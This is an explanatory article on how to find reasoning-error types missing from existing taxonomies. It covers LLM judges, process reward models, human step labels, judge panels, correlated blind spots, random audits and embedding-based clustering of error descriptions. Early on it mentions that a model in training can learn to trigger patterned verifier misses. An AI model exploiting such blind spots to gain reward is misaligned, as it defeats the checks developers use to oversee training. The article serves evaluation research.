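# Finding reasoning-error types that an existing taxonomy lacks

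## What does it mean for an error type to be missing?

A verifier is a system that judges whether reasoning is correct, either as a whole or step by step. Developers of large language models (LLMs) rely on verifiers because their models now write solutions with hundreds of steps, more than people can read at scale. Developers use the verdicts to choose which solutions enter the training data and which outputs to reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets a numerical score for what it produces. The verdicts also influence where developers think a model goes wrong.

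*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, groups verifiers by what they compare a response with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test it against a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, such as a program against its unit tests or a formal proof in the proof language Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models. One that is prompted or trained to act as a verifier is called an LLM judge, and a process reward model is a variant that scores individual steps. An answer checker does not examine the steps, so it passes a solution that reaches the right number by a broken argument. LLM judges therefore do most of the checking of arguments in ordinary prose, and they reject some sound steps and accept some flawed ones.

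A missed error is one that the verifier accepted. Some misses are random, while others depend on some property of the response. These patterned misses do more harm because, as *Checking the Checkers* points out, a model in training can learn to trigger them but not random ones.

### Lists of error types and their uses

An error type is a recurring way in which reasoning goes wrong. Its definition describes the mechanism, not the subject matter, so "divides by a quantity that may be zero" is an error type and "gets geometry problems wrong" is not. A taxonomy is a list of named error types with definitions. Published taxonomies differ a lot in length. *MMErroR* (2026), a test for models that read images and text, has 4 types. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) has 9 categories with 22 subcategories, and *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has 8 categories with 56 subcategories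 for mathematics alone.

People use error taxonomies to label mistakes. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) sampled 100 wrong responses for each language and setting, then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to give each response one of five labels based on its most critical mistake. The label counts show how a model tends to fail in each language.

Researchers also use taxonomies to create errors. Testing a judge requires reasoning with a flaw whose location is already known. Because no such labels exist, *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a study of how LLMs reason about software vulnerabilities, plants known errors in valid records. Planted errors can also be used for training. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a training set of 20,000 corrupted examples, built around error types such as circular references and confusing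 AND with OR.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *REASONINGLENS*, built a small test of this kind, LensBench, which could include only errors that fit its taxonomy. They started with long reasoning traces (the written-out steps of a model's solution) and had GPT-5.4 filter out those that already contained errors. Using a list of five types (overthinking, safety, knowledge error, logical error, formal error), GPT-5.4 then chose a place in each remaining trace, picked a compatible type and rewrote the passage to contain that error. Human reviewers kept an error only if it unambiguously satisfied exactly one of the five categories, which left 130 traces.

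An error that fits none of the five types cannot be included in that test, so it cannot lower any model's score. A good result on listed types therefore gives no information about unlisted ones. For example, the best model in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached an overall F1 of 82.3 (F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the model flags, on a scale to 100). It scored 98.5 on safety errors but 60.3 on logical errors, and it found fewer than half of the logical errors that GPT-5.4 had planted. If the list had lacked the category "logical error", the overall F1 would have been higher and readers could not have seen this weakness.

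A judge that does well on known error types sometimes does tolerably on a missing one, but its score on the known types can be a poor guide. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025) tested this in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, using errors in dialogue, which are quite different from errors in proofs. They split the error types into known and unknown, trained a detector on the known ones only, and measured how often it assigned errors of both sorts to the right type. With an even split, accuracy on one dataset was 48 percent for known types and 22 percent for unknown ones. On another dataset it was 67 and 62 percent. At a different split of that second dataset, the detector did better on the unknown types, with 68 percent against 46.

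Errors of omission are likely to be missed. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared people and six vision-language models at finding planted flaws, and both found a missing premise harder to spot than an inconsistency or a fabrication. A benchmark can also leave whole kinds of reasoning almost untested. According to *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026), a high score on LLMAggreFact, a benchmark for checking claims against documents, mostly reflects the ability to find and match the right passage, and very few of its claims require numerical reasoning.

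### Four cases

Two questions sort any actual error: whether the verifier rejected it, and whether the taxonomy has a type for it.

| | The taxonomy has the type | The taxonomy lacks the type |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier rejected the error** | caught and named | caught but unnamed |
| **The verifier accepted the error** | missed but named | missed and unnamed |

An error is an unknown unknown only if it is both missed and unnamed. A missed error that has a name is a more ordinary problem, because developers can use the existing definition to generate more examples, measure the weakness and train against it.

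A caught but unnamed error leaves a trace, because the judge has flagged the step and an annotator has found no label that fits. If the taxonomy has a residual category such as "other", the error can be filed there until somebody reads it. The list by Wang and colleagues has several such categories, including "other logical-reasoning error", but many lists have none. *MMErroR* requires a model to choose among four predefined types, so an error of a fifth type would get the nearest label, and the results would not show that the label was a poor fit. An unknown unknown, an error that nobody has noticed, can be put in a residual category only after a second reader finds what the verifier missed.

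An error's position in the table can change in two independent ways. It moves one column to the left when someone writes a definition for it, and one row up when someone improves the verifier.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" is older than LLM judges and once had a slightly different sense. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) applied it to classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. There it meant cases that a classifier got wrong with high confidence, such as a page of hate speech labeled harmless. Cases on which the classifier had low confidence were called "known unknowns". The usual practice of sending low-confidence cases to human reviewers could not find the unknown unknowns, so the researchers paid people up to 50 cents a page to look for them, with higher rewards for errors made with more confidence. Of the pages submitted as missed hate speech or false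 alarms, 27 percent exposed an error, compared with 9 percent in a sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores.

Five years later, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, turned the search into an algorithm. In their example, a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats learns to go by color, so it labels all white dogs as cats with high confidence. The method assumes that such errors cluster together rather than occurring at random. It also assumes that the available features (fur color, nose shape, whiskers) are enough to tell one group of errors from another. Lakkaraju and colleagues concede that without informative features, no method would beat blind search. Such features are easy to name for a photograph of a dog but not for a flawed proof. In computer security, *Wild Patterns* (2017) drew a different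 distinction, between attacks that a designer has modeled and attacks that nobody has.

The classifier researchers looked at a model's confidence on a single case. Whether an error type is missing from a taxonomy depends instead on whether anyone has described it. If a judge confidently approves a circular argument, the error is an unknown unknown in the 2011 sense, but its type is not missing if the taxonomy already lists "circular argument".

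### One error at three levels of detail

Whether a type is on the list sounds like a matter of looking it up. An example from Wang and colleagues shows why it is not. Their system, a panel of LLM judges that reads a solution and reports defects, was checking an attempt at an olympiad problem about sequences of positive integers. At one point the attempt needs the roots of the equation

r^k + r^(k−1) + … + r − k = 0,

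where k is a whole number, at least 2. One root is r = 1. The attempt asserts that every other root has absolute value below 1. It needs this because it writes the difference between neighboring terms of the sequence as a constant plus multiples of powers of the other roots. If those roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value, the powers shrink to nothing and the difference settles down to a constant.

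For k = 2 the left side factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so r = −2 is a root, and its powers grow. The claim is wrong for every k. If |r| ≤ 1, then each of the k terms r, r², …, r^k has absolute value at most 1, so their sum can equal k only if every term equals 1, which forces r = 1. All the other roots therefore lie outside the unit circle, the opposite of the attempt's claim. The attempt's argument ruled out other roots with absolute value 1 but did not cover roots with larger absolute value.

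On the five-type list by Zhang and colleagues, this is a logical error, or perhaps a knowledge error if one thinks of the claim as a false fact. Either way, it fits a type already on the list.

At least three of the 56 subcategories in *Reasoning Jury* also fit this error: "incorrect claim about a mathematical fact", "reversing direction of inequality or bound", and "incomplete case analysis or verification", which belongs to a different top-level category. The error is still not new, although two careful annotators could label it differently without either being wrong.

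In a finer description, the argument goes wrong by concluding that a quantity lies below a bound after showing only that it does not equal the bound. None of the 56 subcategories has this definition, so the error is a new type at this level of description. It is a plausible type because the same mistake can occur outside problems about polynomials. For example, someone might prove that a function is never zero and conclude that it is positive.

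One can keep dividing error types until they are too narrow to be useful. "Misplaces the roots of r^k + … + r − k" would be new to any published taxonomy, but it describes an error on one problem rather than a general kind of reasoning error.

A taxonomy's granularity is how finely it divides errors, and a count of "new types" means little until the granularity is fixed. A list of five broad types can look complete for years because nearly any error fits under "logical error". Granularity also affects whether a list ever reaches saturation, the point at which more data adds no new types.

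The broad label has a drawback that appears only when people use it to generate errors. A model asked to plant a "logical error" may produce many non sequiturs and contradictions but never confuse "not equal to" with "less than". The tests then lack that error, even though the label covers it. A sensible category is probably one whose members a judge tends to catch or miss together. If the judge catches most logical errors but always misses this confusion, the category is too wide.

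### When a find counts as a new type

An error whose description matches nothing in the taxonomy is only a candidate for a new type. To count as one, it must recur, have its own mechanism, and fit no existing definition, and annotators working independently must be able to recognize it.

Researchers handle recurrence very differently. Wang and colleagues had a language model add an entry to their taxonomy whenever a single defect fit no existing entry, then merged near-duplicates at the end. Petrak and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of cases per type to keep the list from becoming too fine-grained. Attenberg and colleagues tested for recurrence more indirectly. They trained a new classifier only on the errors their workers had found, reasoning that it could not learn anything from unrelated errors. They concluded that the errors formed coherent areas that the original model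 had missed.

Requiring an error type to describe a mechanism rules out some existing categories. "Modular arithmetic error", one of the 56 subcategories, names a topic, not a mechanism. *Learning from Mistakes* lists "incorrect ground truth", which is a fault in the answer key, not in the reasoning.

Checking a candidate error type against an existing taxonomy requires definitions of the taxonomy's categories, not just their names. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) defines its five categories and gives decision rules. When an error fits several categories, a fixed order of priority determines the label. A gap in disciplinary knowledge takes priority over a misunderstanding, which takes priority over a logical error, and so on. This makes labelling consistent, but a new kind of logical error will go unnoticed wherever it occurs together with a gap in knowledge.

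Agreement between annotators is the easiest condition to satisfy in the wrong way. The reviewers of LensBench discarded every ambiguous case, which is reasonable for a test but removes errors that fit two categories badly and none well, the evidence that a missing type would leave. A fairer check is to give the new definition and a mixed set of errors to people who did not write the definition, and see whether they pick out the same errors. A taxonomy built by a language model should be checked the same way, since Wang and colleagues warn that a second run of their procedure can produce slightly different labels.

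The false claim about the roots meets two of the four conditions. It has a mechanism, and no definition on those lists covers it at the finest useful level. But it is only one instance, and we would need more missed errors to tell whether "not equal, therefore less" occurs often enough for strangers to recognize it.

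## How are errors that a verifier accepted found at all?

A verifier's output doesn't distinguish the sound steps it accepted from the flawed ones, so researchers need another source of information to find the errors it missed. They can use human labels on each step, final answers, execution and formal proof, stronger judges or panels, disagreement between judges, and random audits. All of these leave some errors undetected, and researchers can't identify an error type if they never find an example of it.

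### Human labels

The most direct method is to have experts read every step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hard2Verify* for solutions to 80 problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the team discarded unsuitable ones, leaving 200 with 1,860 steps in total. Annotators, most of them with advanced training in mathematics, could consult the official solutions, and reviewers went over the labels three more times. They marked 780 steps as wrong. The work took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step.

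Under the strict grading, a step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, relies on a result without justifying it, or builds on an earlier mistake. The 780 wrong steps therefore come from a smaller number of separate mistakes, and anyone looking for error types has to pick out the steps where a mistake begins.

Once the steps are labeled, any verifier can be tested on them, and every wrong step it accepts is a missed error. Weak verifiers accept nearly all the wrong steps. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3, which is the average of the percentage of correct steps it accepted and the percentage of wrong steps it rejected. Its balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the same two percentages, was only 18.4, because a harmonic mean is low if either value is low. These scores imply that the model accepted about 98 percent of the correct steps and rejected only about 10 percent of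 the wrong ones.

Human labels cannot expose errors that the annotators also missed, and they cover only the material that somebody paid experts to read. Hard2Verify, for example, contains competition mathematics without images, so it cannot show which errors a verifier misses in legal arguments or in reading diagrams.

### Final answers, execution and formal proof

Checking final answers takes much less work. If a verifier accepted a solution with a wrong answer, at least one step must be wrong, unless the answer key itself is wrong. Wang and colleagues had Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super write 1,920 solutions to problems from AIME 2026, a competition with whole-number answers, and had their panel of LLM judges check every solution. The panel found a defect in 372 of the 384 solutions with a wrong answer. The errors it missed in the other 12 can be detected without a mathematician, although somebody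 still has to locate the faulty step.

Comparing final answers misses errors in solutions that still reach the right answer. In the same data, the panel also flagged 505 of the 1,536 solutions with a right answer, about one in three. Nobody compared these flags with human labels, so some will be false alarms. GRACE, a study of unfaithful reasoning steps, found that 49.5 percent of traces with such a step still reached the right answer. Proofs usually have no final answer to compare, and 78.5 percent of the solutions in Hard2Verify are for open-ended problems of this kind.

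Checking final answers is an especially poor way to audit process reward models. According to Pandit and colleagues, these models measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct. If so, an auditor who checks final answers is measuring much the same thing as the model.

Running code can test single claims as well as whole programs. For the olympiad attempt, a short script that computes the roots of the equation for k = 2 can refute the false claim. But a script checks only specific cases, so it will not find a gap in a general argument whose conclusion is true. Tests of a finished program can also miss bad reasoning, since a model can reason badly and still write code that works.

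Translating a written proof into Lean exposes gaps, because Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows. But a failed translation may be the translator's fault. A skilled translator may also repair a gap without noticing, in which case Lean accepts a proof that the original text did not contain.

### Stronger judges and panels

For prose arguments without labels, the usual auditor is another model. On Hard2Verify, Wang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had a precision of 81.7 and a recall of 62.5, so it was usually right when it flagged a step but accepted more than a third of the wrong steps, about 290 of the 780. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a recall of 82.8, so it would be a useful auditor for Opus. It still accepted about 135 wrong steps, and if no stronger judge exists, those have to be found another way.

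Wang and colleagues tested an alternative, a panel called the Reasoning Jury. Every juror gets the problem, the numbered steps and the final response, and lists defects without seeing the other jurors' lists. For each defect, the juror cites the steps, describes the fault, quotes evidence and rates the severity. The lists then go through either consolidation or deliberation.

In consolidation, one model audits the solution afresh, with all the jurors' lists attached as unverified leads. It is told to reject claims that the text does not support, however many jurors made them, to merge duplicates, and to add defects that every juror overlooked. The merging combines reports about a single solution and does not group descriptions into error types. In deliberation, the jurors take turns arguing and re-read the solution each time. A moderator who sees only the discussion chooses the speakers and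 ends the debate when a full round adds nothing new.

| Judge or panel on Hard2Verify | Precision | Recall | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 alone | 81.7 | 62.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 78.8 | 82.8 | 83.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b alone, best of three runs | 85.0 | 55.3 | 69.3 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, all flags pooled | 80.8 | 74.1 | 80.2 |
| Three runs of gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 80.8 | 78.6 | 82.3 |
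| Five models including GPT-5.4, all flags pooled | 72.2 | 88.4 | 81.5 |
| Five models including GPT-5.4, deliberation | 77.5 | 87.1 | 84.4 |

A judge overlooks different errors on different readings, so combining readings raises recall. Pooling the flags from three runs of one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, raises recall from 55 to 74 percent, and deliberation raises it to 79. The model can therefore catch many of the errors it misses on a single run. Deliberation had the higher balanced F1 in four of the six panels for which Wang and colleagues compared it with pooling.

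A majority vote loses this gain because jurors seldom flag exactly the same steps. Requiring more than half of them to agree cut recall to between 38 and 63 percent. An objection that only one juror raised is therefore worth keeping when collecting missed errors. Researchers often discard such disagreements as noise. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, for instance, leaves out about 6,300 of 30,400 claims because GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. Some of those verdicts presumably identified missed errors.

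With deliberation, the panel of gpt-oss-120b cost $12.35 for the whole benchmark at list prices, against $79.13 for a single pass by Opus 4.6, even though it used 7.6 times as many tokens and made 2,173 model calls to Opus's 200. Deliberation is slow because each juror's turn has to wait for the one before it. Consolidation cost $6.50 and reached a balanced F1 of 80.3.

Wang and colleagues report that the gpt-oss-120b panel is nearly as accurate as GPT-5.4 and costs a fraction as much. But GPT-5.4 alone scored 83.9, and no panel without it matched that. The five-model panel that included it scored only half a point higher, well within the margin of error.

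Balanced F1, however, is the wrong measure for discovery. Pooling the flags of all five models caught about 44 wrong steps that GPT-5.4 had accepted, even though the other four models are weaker judges. It also added about 90 false alarms, so about two in three new flags were mistaken. Someone has to check the new flags before they can serve as evidence of a new error type.

The scoring also credits a juror for citing a wrong step even if the juror misdescribes the error, which is a problem because a taxonomy needs accurate descriptions. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the descriptions are informative. When Nemotron retried the flagged AIME problems, it got 71.2 percent right with only the list of steps the panel had flagged, and 76.2 percent with the descriptions and severity ratings as well.

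### Why evaluators miss errors in reasoning about code

In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from human labels and used a model only to explain the misses. Their benchmark has 732 pieces of model-written reasoning about code: 341 about writing it, 139 about summarizing it and 252 about finding bugs. Human experts judged 376 of them to be wrong.

Three automatic evaluators then scored the reasoning. ReCEval splits it into premises and conclusions and uses a language-inference model to check whether the conclusions follow from the premises. SocREval has a GPT-4 model write its own answer before grading. CaSE grades each step for relevance and coherence, using only the question and the earlier steps as context.

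An evaluator counted as accepting a piece of reasoning if it gave a score at or above the midpoint of its scale. By this rule, the evaluators disagreed with the human labels 1,069 times, with 709 missed errors and 360 false alarms. If each evaluator scored all 732 items, they accepted about 63 percent of the wrong reasoning and rejected about 34 percent of the correct reasoning. The 709 missed errors come from at most 376 flawed pieces of reasoning, since several evaluators can miss the same one, so they are less varied than 709 separate errors would be.

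GPT-5.2 diagnosed each mismatch from the task, the reasoning, a description of the evaluator and a log of the evaluator's intermediate results. The prompt included whether the reasoning was right, so GPT-5.2 had to explain the misjudgment but not detect it. It then extracted two to four short free-text labels from each diagnosis. An embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers so that similar phrases get similar numbers, grouped the labels, and GPT-5.2 merged the groups into five categories. A mismatch can belong to more than one category.

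| Limitation of the evaluator | Missed errors | False alarms | Share of cases by evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not check claims against outside evidence | 85.4% | 14.6% | CaSE 44.0%, SocREval 41.6%, ReCEval 14.4% |
| Does not notice that the task is ambiguous, or how the reasoning handles this | 77.4% | 22.6% | SocREval 36.5%, CaSE 33.3%, ReCEval 30.2% |
| Combines the scores of single steps badly | 24.7% | 75.3% | ReCEval 70.5%, CaSE 29.5% |
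| Grades against its own answer | 97.3% | 2.7% | SocREval only |
| Misunderstands statements about code | 9.0% | 91.0% | ReCEval only |

Missed errors and false alarms have largely different causes, and a single list of "judge mistakes" would have hidden this difference. Li and colleagues checked 65 cases by hand and found the diagnosis and labels valid in 61. The merging prompt prohibited an "other" category, so it is less reassuring that the five categories cover every case.

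The categories also describe faults of the evaluators, not types of reasoning error. In one case, a model had to write a function that resets Python's logging system. Its plan called `logging.shutdown()`, which the documentation reserves for programs about to exit. CaSE gave the plan full marks and SocREval gave it 4 out of 5. Li and colleagues attribute the miss to a lack of outside evidence. The reasoning error would be something like "uses a tool outside the conditions it was made for". Somebody has to identify the reasoning error in each case before the pool can add anything to a taxonomy of such errors.

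### Shared blind spots

The main objection to model auditors is that an auditor with the same blind spots as the verifier will miss the same errors. In one SocREval example, the task was to list "silenced" arguments, but the word was not defined. The solution assumed it meant arguments with the value False. SocREval's own answer made the same assumption, so it gave the solution 5 out of 5.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far such overlap goes. Nine judges from seven model families labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct label. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

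k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent votes. With k = 9 and r = 0.391 this comes to 2.18. More judges of the same sort cannot raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6. Shared errors could simply reflect hard items, but difficulty, judged by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

Kohli's counts also show how many of the panel's errors a search for disagreement would find. The panel's majority was wrong on about 280 items. On 29 of these, all nine judges gave the same wrong label, so the search would have missed them. It would have found the other 251, or 90 percent, but only if someone reviewed all 681 items on which the judges differed.

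Other measurements also show that judges' errors overlap a lot. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight judges are equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed does not eliminate shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

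None of these three studies tested the checking of reasoning steps, and effective votes are a measure for voting, whereas discovery needs only one judge to object. The recall figures from Hard2Verify give a more direct estimate. If the five models in the largest panel missed errors independently, their individual recalls imply that all five would have missed about 4 of the 780 wrong steps. In fact, all five missed about 90. Not all of these are blind spots, because some errors are hard for anyone and a few human labels may be wrong. But these steps, which only human readers caught, are the first place to look for any unknown unknowns in Hard2Verify.

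The objection therefore holds for only a minority of errors. Auditors can also reduce the overlap by using judges from different model families. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, using different families would raise the ceiling from about 1.9 effective votes to 2.9, a small improvement.

Tools give an auditor information that the verifier lacked. Li and colleagues built a judge, VERA, on the small model GPT-4o-mini and gave it web search. It caught the `logging.shutdown()` error by consulting the documentation. On reasoning about real software issues, the association between its scores and the human labels was 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without search it was −0.04, no better than chance. But search helps only with claims that somebody has documented, and would do little to find a subtle gap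 in a new proof.

People's judgments overlap less than models' do. On Kohli's three datasets, the human annotators amounted to 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. This comparison may somewhat overstate the difference, because the correct labels were a human majority view.

### Random audits

In a random audit, people read a random sample of the steps that the verifier accepted. No other model has to flag a step first, so an error that every model misses is as likely to be sampled as any other accepted step. An audit is also the simplest way to estimate how often the verifier's approvals are wrong. Precision and recall on Hard2Verify imply that 23 percent of the steps that Opus 4.6 accepted were wrong, as were 13 percent of those that GPT-5.4 accepted. At those rates, a sample of a few hundred steps would contain dozens of errors.

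If an error type occurs in only one of every 1,000 accepted steps, an auditor has to read about 3,000 steps for a 95 percent chance of seeing it once. That takes 800 hours at the pace of the Hard2Verify annotators, and one instance is not enough to establish a type. A targeted hunt, like the one Attenberg and colleagues paid for, finds more errors than sampling evenly. It takes less work to estimate how many errors two searches both missed from the overlap between their finds, as ecologists do with capture-recapture, but the estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same errors.

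An audit also finds only the errors its readers notice. People tend to overlook missing premises, so even a careful human audit can undercount errors of omission.

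## What does clustering reveal, and what does it hide?

A large audit can find thousands of errors, more than anyone wants to read one by one. In clustering, a language model describes each error in free text, an algorithm groups similar descriptions, and people study the groups. Nobody supplies a list of types beforehand, so a group may be a type that existing taxonomies lack.

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) used this method to build a taxonomy from scratch. It examined whether the documents given to a model support each step of its reasoning, either directly or by valid deduction. Ten models wrote 160,000 reasoning traces, with over 640,000 steps, while answering questions from four datasets. MuSiQue and 2WikiMHQA require chaining facts from Wikipedia, and ReClor and LogiQA come from logic exams.

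### From critiques to eight types

For each model, Pham and colleagues took every trace with a wrong final answer and 2,000 with a right one. The critic, an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-27B, read one step at a time, along with the documents and the earlier steps. When it judged a step unsupported, it described the fault in two or three sentences and added up to three short tags, such as "fabricated entity". It flagged over 30,000 steps.

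An embedding model then turned each description and its tags into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where similar descriptions are close together.

Groups are hard to find in such a space because most points are almost equally far from each other. Here, an algorithm called UMAP therefore reduces the space to ten dimensions. It links each point to its 15 nearest neighbors and looks for an arrangement in which linked points stay close and unlinked ones move apart. The result mostly preserves neighborhoods, but the distances between remote groups mean little.

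Next, an algorithm called HDBSCAN finds regions where the points lie densely. It starts with a high density threshold and gradually lowers it. As the threshold falls, clusters appear, grow and merge. HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that last over a wide range of thresholds and contain a minimum number of points, and it labels all other points as noise. The user chooses the minimum size, which Pham and colleagues set at 50, but not the number of clusters. The algorithm found 138 clusters containing 86 percent of the descriptions and labeled the other 14 percent, about 4,300, as noise.

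Qwen named each cluster from its typical descriptions and most frequent tags. The researchers then merged clusters that shared a mechanism, which left eight types. Four concern evidence:

- Groundedness Violation: no document supports the claim.
- Contradiction: a document states the opposite.
- Confusion: the step attaches real information to the wrong person or thing.
- Evidence Neglect: the step treats information as missing although it is there.

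The other four concern inference:

- Reversed Reasoning: the step swaps a condition and its consequence.
- Wrong Argument Reading: the step mistakes what the passage argues.
- Rule Violation: the step breaks a constraint that the passage states.
- Overreaching Claim: the conclusion is stronger than the premises allow.

People can recognize these types. Trained annotators who labeled steps independently agreed on the category with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). But the annotation form offered only the four evidence types or four inference types, depending on the dataset, so the agreement gives no information about errors that fit none of them.

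The types also help judges find errors. Google's Gemma-4-31B reached an F1 of 77.5 at spotting unsupported steps with the taxonomy in its prompt, compared with 68.8 without it. Qwen3.5-27B scored 74.6 with the taxonomy and 68.7 without it. The critic that collected the errors had to work without a taxonomy, so it probably missed some that it would have caught with one. Clustering can group only errors that have already been flagged. It can reveal unnamed types among those errors, but it can find types that the critic missed entirely only if researchers add examples from another source, such as human labels.

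### Clusters that follow the topic

Seven of the 20 largest clusters fall under Confusion, including "Genealogical Relationship Confusion" (338 cases), "Geographic and Entity Conflation" (295) and "Geographical Cultural Conflation" (185). Mixing up two cousins and mixing up two cities are the same kind of mistake, but a critic describes them in different words, and the embedding reflects that difference in wording.

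Merging by hand repairs this split only if every piece is large enough to form a cluster. Suppose a mechanism occurs 120 times, spread evenly over four topics. Each topic then has 30 cases, fewer than the minimum cluster size of 50, so the mechanism may form no cluster.

Merging can also erase a useful distinction. The 333 cases of "Historical Anachronism" were merged into Confusion too. Judging by the name, these steps put something in the wrong historical period, and losing track of the order of events is arguably a separate mechanism.

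Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present *ProbeLLM*, a system that searches for questions a model gets wrong. They warn that embedding the questions alone tends to group failures by topic, so they add a description of the error to each question before embedding it. Pham and colleagues left the question out and still got clusters by topic, because a description of an error has to mention what the error was about.

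### One cluster with 10,700 errors

The largest cluster, "Formal Logical Fallacy", had the opposite fault of grouping all the inference errors together. It contained about 10,700 descriptions, roughly 40 percent of all those clustered. The critic had described these errors in generic terms, such as "the conclusion does not follow", and no algorithm can separate errors when their descriptions omit what distinguishes them.

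Pham and colleagues therefore ran the pipeline again on about 11,000 errors from the two logic datasets. This time they prompted for the logical structure, meaning the form of the premises, the operation attempted and the pattern of the error. HDBSCAN found 53 subclusters, which they merged into the four inference types. Without this second pass, the taxonomy would have had a single type for all bad inferences. The four types are similar in size, from 21 to 28 percent, which the researchers regard as confirmation that each is a distinct mechanism. That does not follow, since dividing a single mechanism could also produce four types of similar size.

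The split between evidence errors and inference errors depends on how the researchers categorized the clusters. According to the paper, at least 97 percent of errors in the Wikipedia datasets concern evidence. But the researchers assigned "Invalid Logical Leaps" (1,500 cases) and "Unsubstantiated Deduction" (261) to Groundedness Violation, an evidence category, although both names describe bad inferences. Nearly all these cases must come from the Wikipedia datasets, because the logic datasets contributed only 118 evidence errors in total. Counting these cases as inference errors would raise the inference share in the Wikipedia datasets from about 2.5 percent to 13 percent.

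### How rare can a type be?

With a minimum cluster size of 50 and about 30,000 descriptions, a type that makes up less than 0.17 percent of the errors cannot form a cluster. If confusing "not equal" with "less than" accounted for one error in 1,000, it would appear about 30 times, too few even if the embedding put all 30 side by side. The researchers would need 50,000 flagged errors to have a chance of seeing it form a cluster.

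The exact limit is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The 20 largest clusters contain about 23,100 descriptions, which leaves roughly 3,300 for the other 118, an average of 28 each. HDBSCAN never returns a cluster below the minimum size, so either the minimum was lower than 50 or one of the counts is wrong. With a minimum of 25, the limit would be about 0.08 percent.

Lowering the minimum cluster size can help, but it also produces more clusters that are accidents of wording. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) clustered short titles of failures with a different algorithm and no minimum size, and most of the clusters had one to three members. The result also depended on the embedding model and on how similar two titles had to be to share a cluster.

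### Would another critic find the same types?

Pham and colleagues ran two checks with Gemma-4-31B instead of Qwen as the critic. In the first, they assigned each of Gemma's descriptions to the original cluster with the nearest center. In the second, they reran the whole discovery process, with Gemma writing the critiques and naming the new clusters and people doing the merging. The table gives each type's share of the evidence errors or of the inference errors. The columns do not sum to 100 percent because some errors have no type.

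| Type | Qwen, original clusters | Gemma, nearest original cluster | Gemma, new clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness Violation | 39.5% | 42.5% | 40.2% |
| Confusion | 47.2% | 44.2% | 38.5% |
| Evidence Neglect | 6.9% | 5.2% | 11.7% |
| Contradiction | 5.4% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Rule Violation | 27.4% | 26.2% | 21.1% |
| Reversed Reasoning | 25.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Overreaching Claim | 23.8% | 28.4% | 30.3% |
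| Wrong Argument Reading | 21.7% | 25.7% | 29.1% |

The first check cannot reveal a new type because it assigns every description to the nearest existing cluster, however badly it fits. As evidence of a good fit, Pham and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.849, out of a maximum of 1, between Gemma's descriptions and the nearest cluster centers. But an average can hide a minority of poor fits, and the figure means little without a baseline because all descriptions of errors resemble each other somewhat. To correct for this resemblance, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) subtract the average embedding before comparing failures in *ProbeAgent*.

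The first check does show how much the choice of critic matters. With a different critic, Reversed Reasoning fell from 25.7 to 13.3 percent on the same steps. Pham and colleagues write that the ranking of the inference types is preserved, but in their table Reversed Reasoning drops from second place to last and Overreaching Claim rises from third to first. A common type would still form a cluster after such a change, but a rare one might not, since a type with 80 descriptions from one critic might have only 40 from the other.

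The shares are also in doubt. The original cluster list has about 3,600 descriptions under Contradiction, roughly a quarter of all evidence errors, but the table above gives 5.4 percent for Qwen. The paper does not explain the difference.

The second check is a better test because new clusters could have required a ninth type, yet it produced the same eight. Pham and colleagues say that this run made no reference to the original taxonomy, but they do not say whether the people who merged the clusters already knew it. People without that knowledge would be very unlikely to arrive at the same eight types under the same names.

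Some of the merging also looks forced. The original run put "False Negatives on Explicit Context" under Evidence Neglect. The new run put "False Negative Context Claim", which makes up 18.8 percent of all inference errors, under Wrong Argument Reading. Judging by the name, these steps deny something the passage states, which is different from misreading an argument. They may be a fifth inference type that the old list lacked. The new run was also coarser, with nine clusters across the four inference types compared with 53 in the original.

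Both critics used the same prompt, which is another reason for them to agree. Its instructions were to describe whatever the critic observed, but it also included examples of errors, such as introducing information that is not in the context, contradicting the context, and missing available information. Three of the four evidence types closely match these examples.

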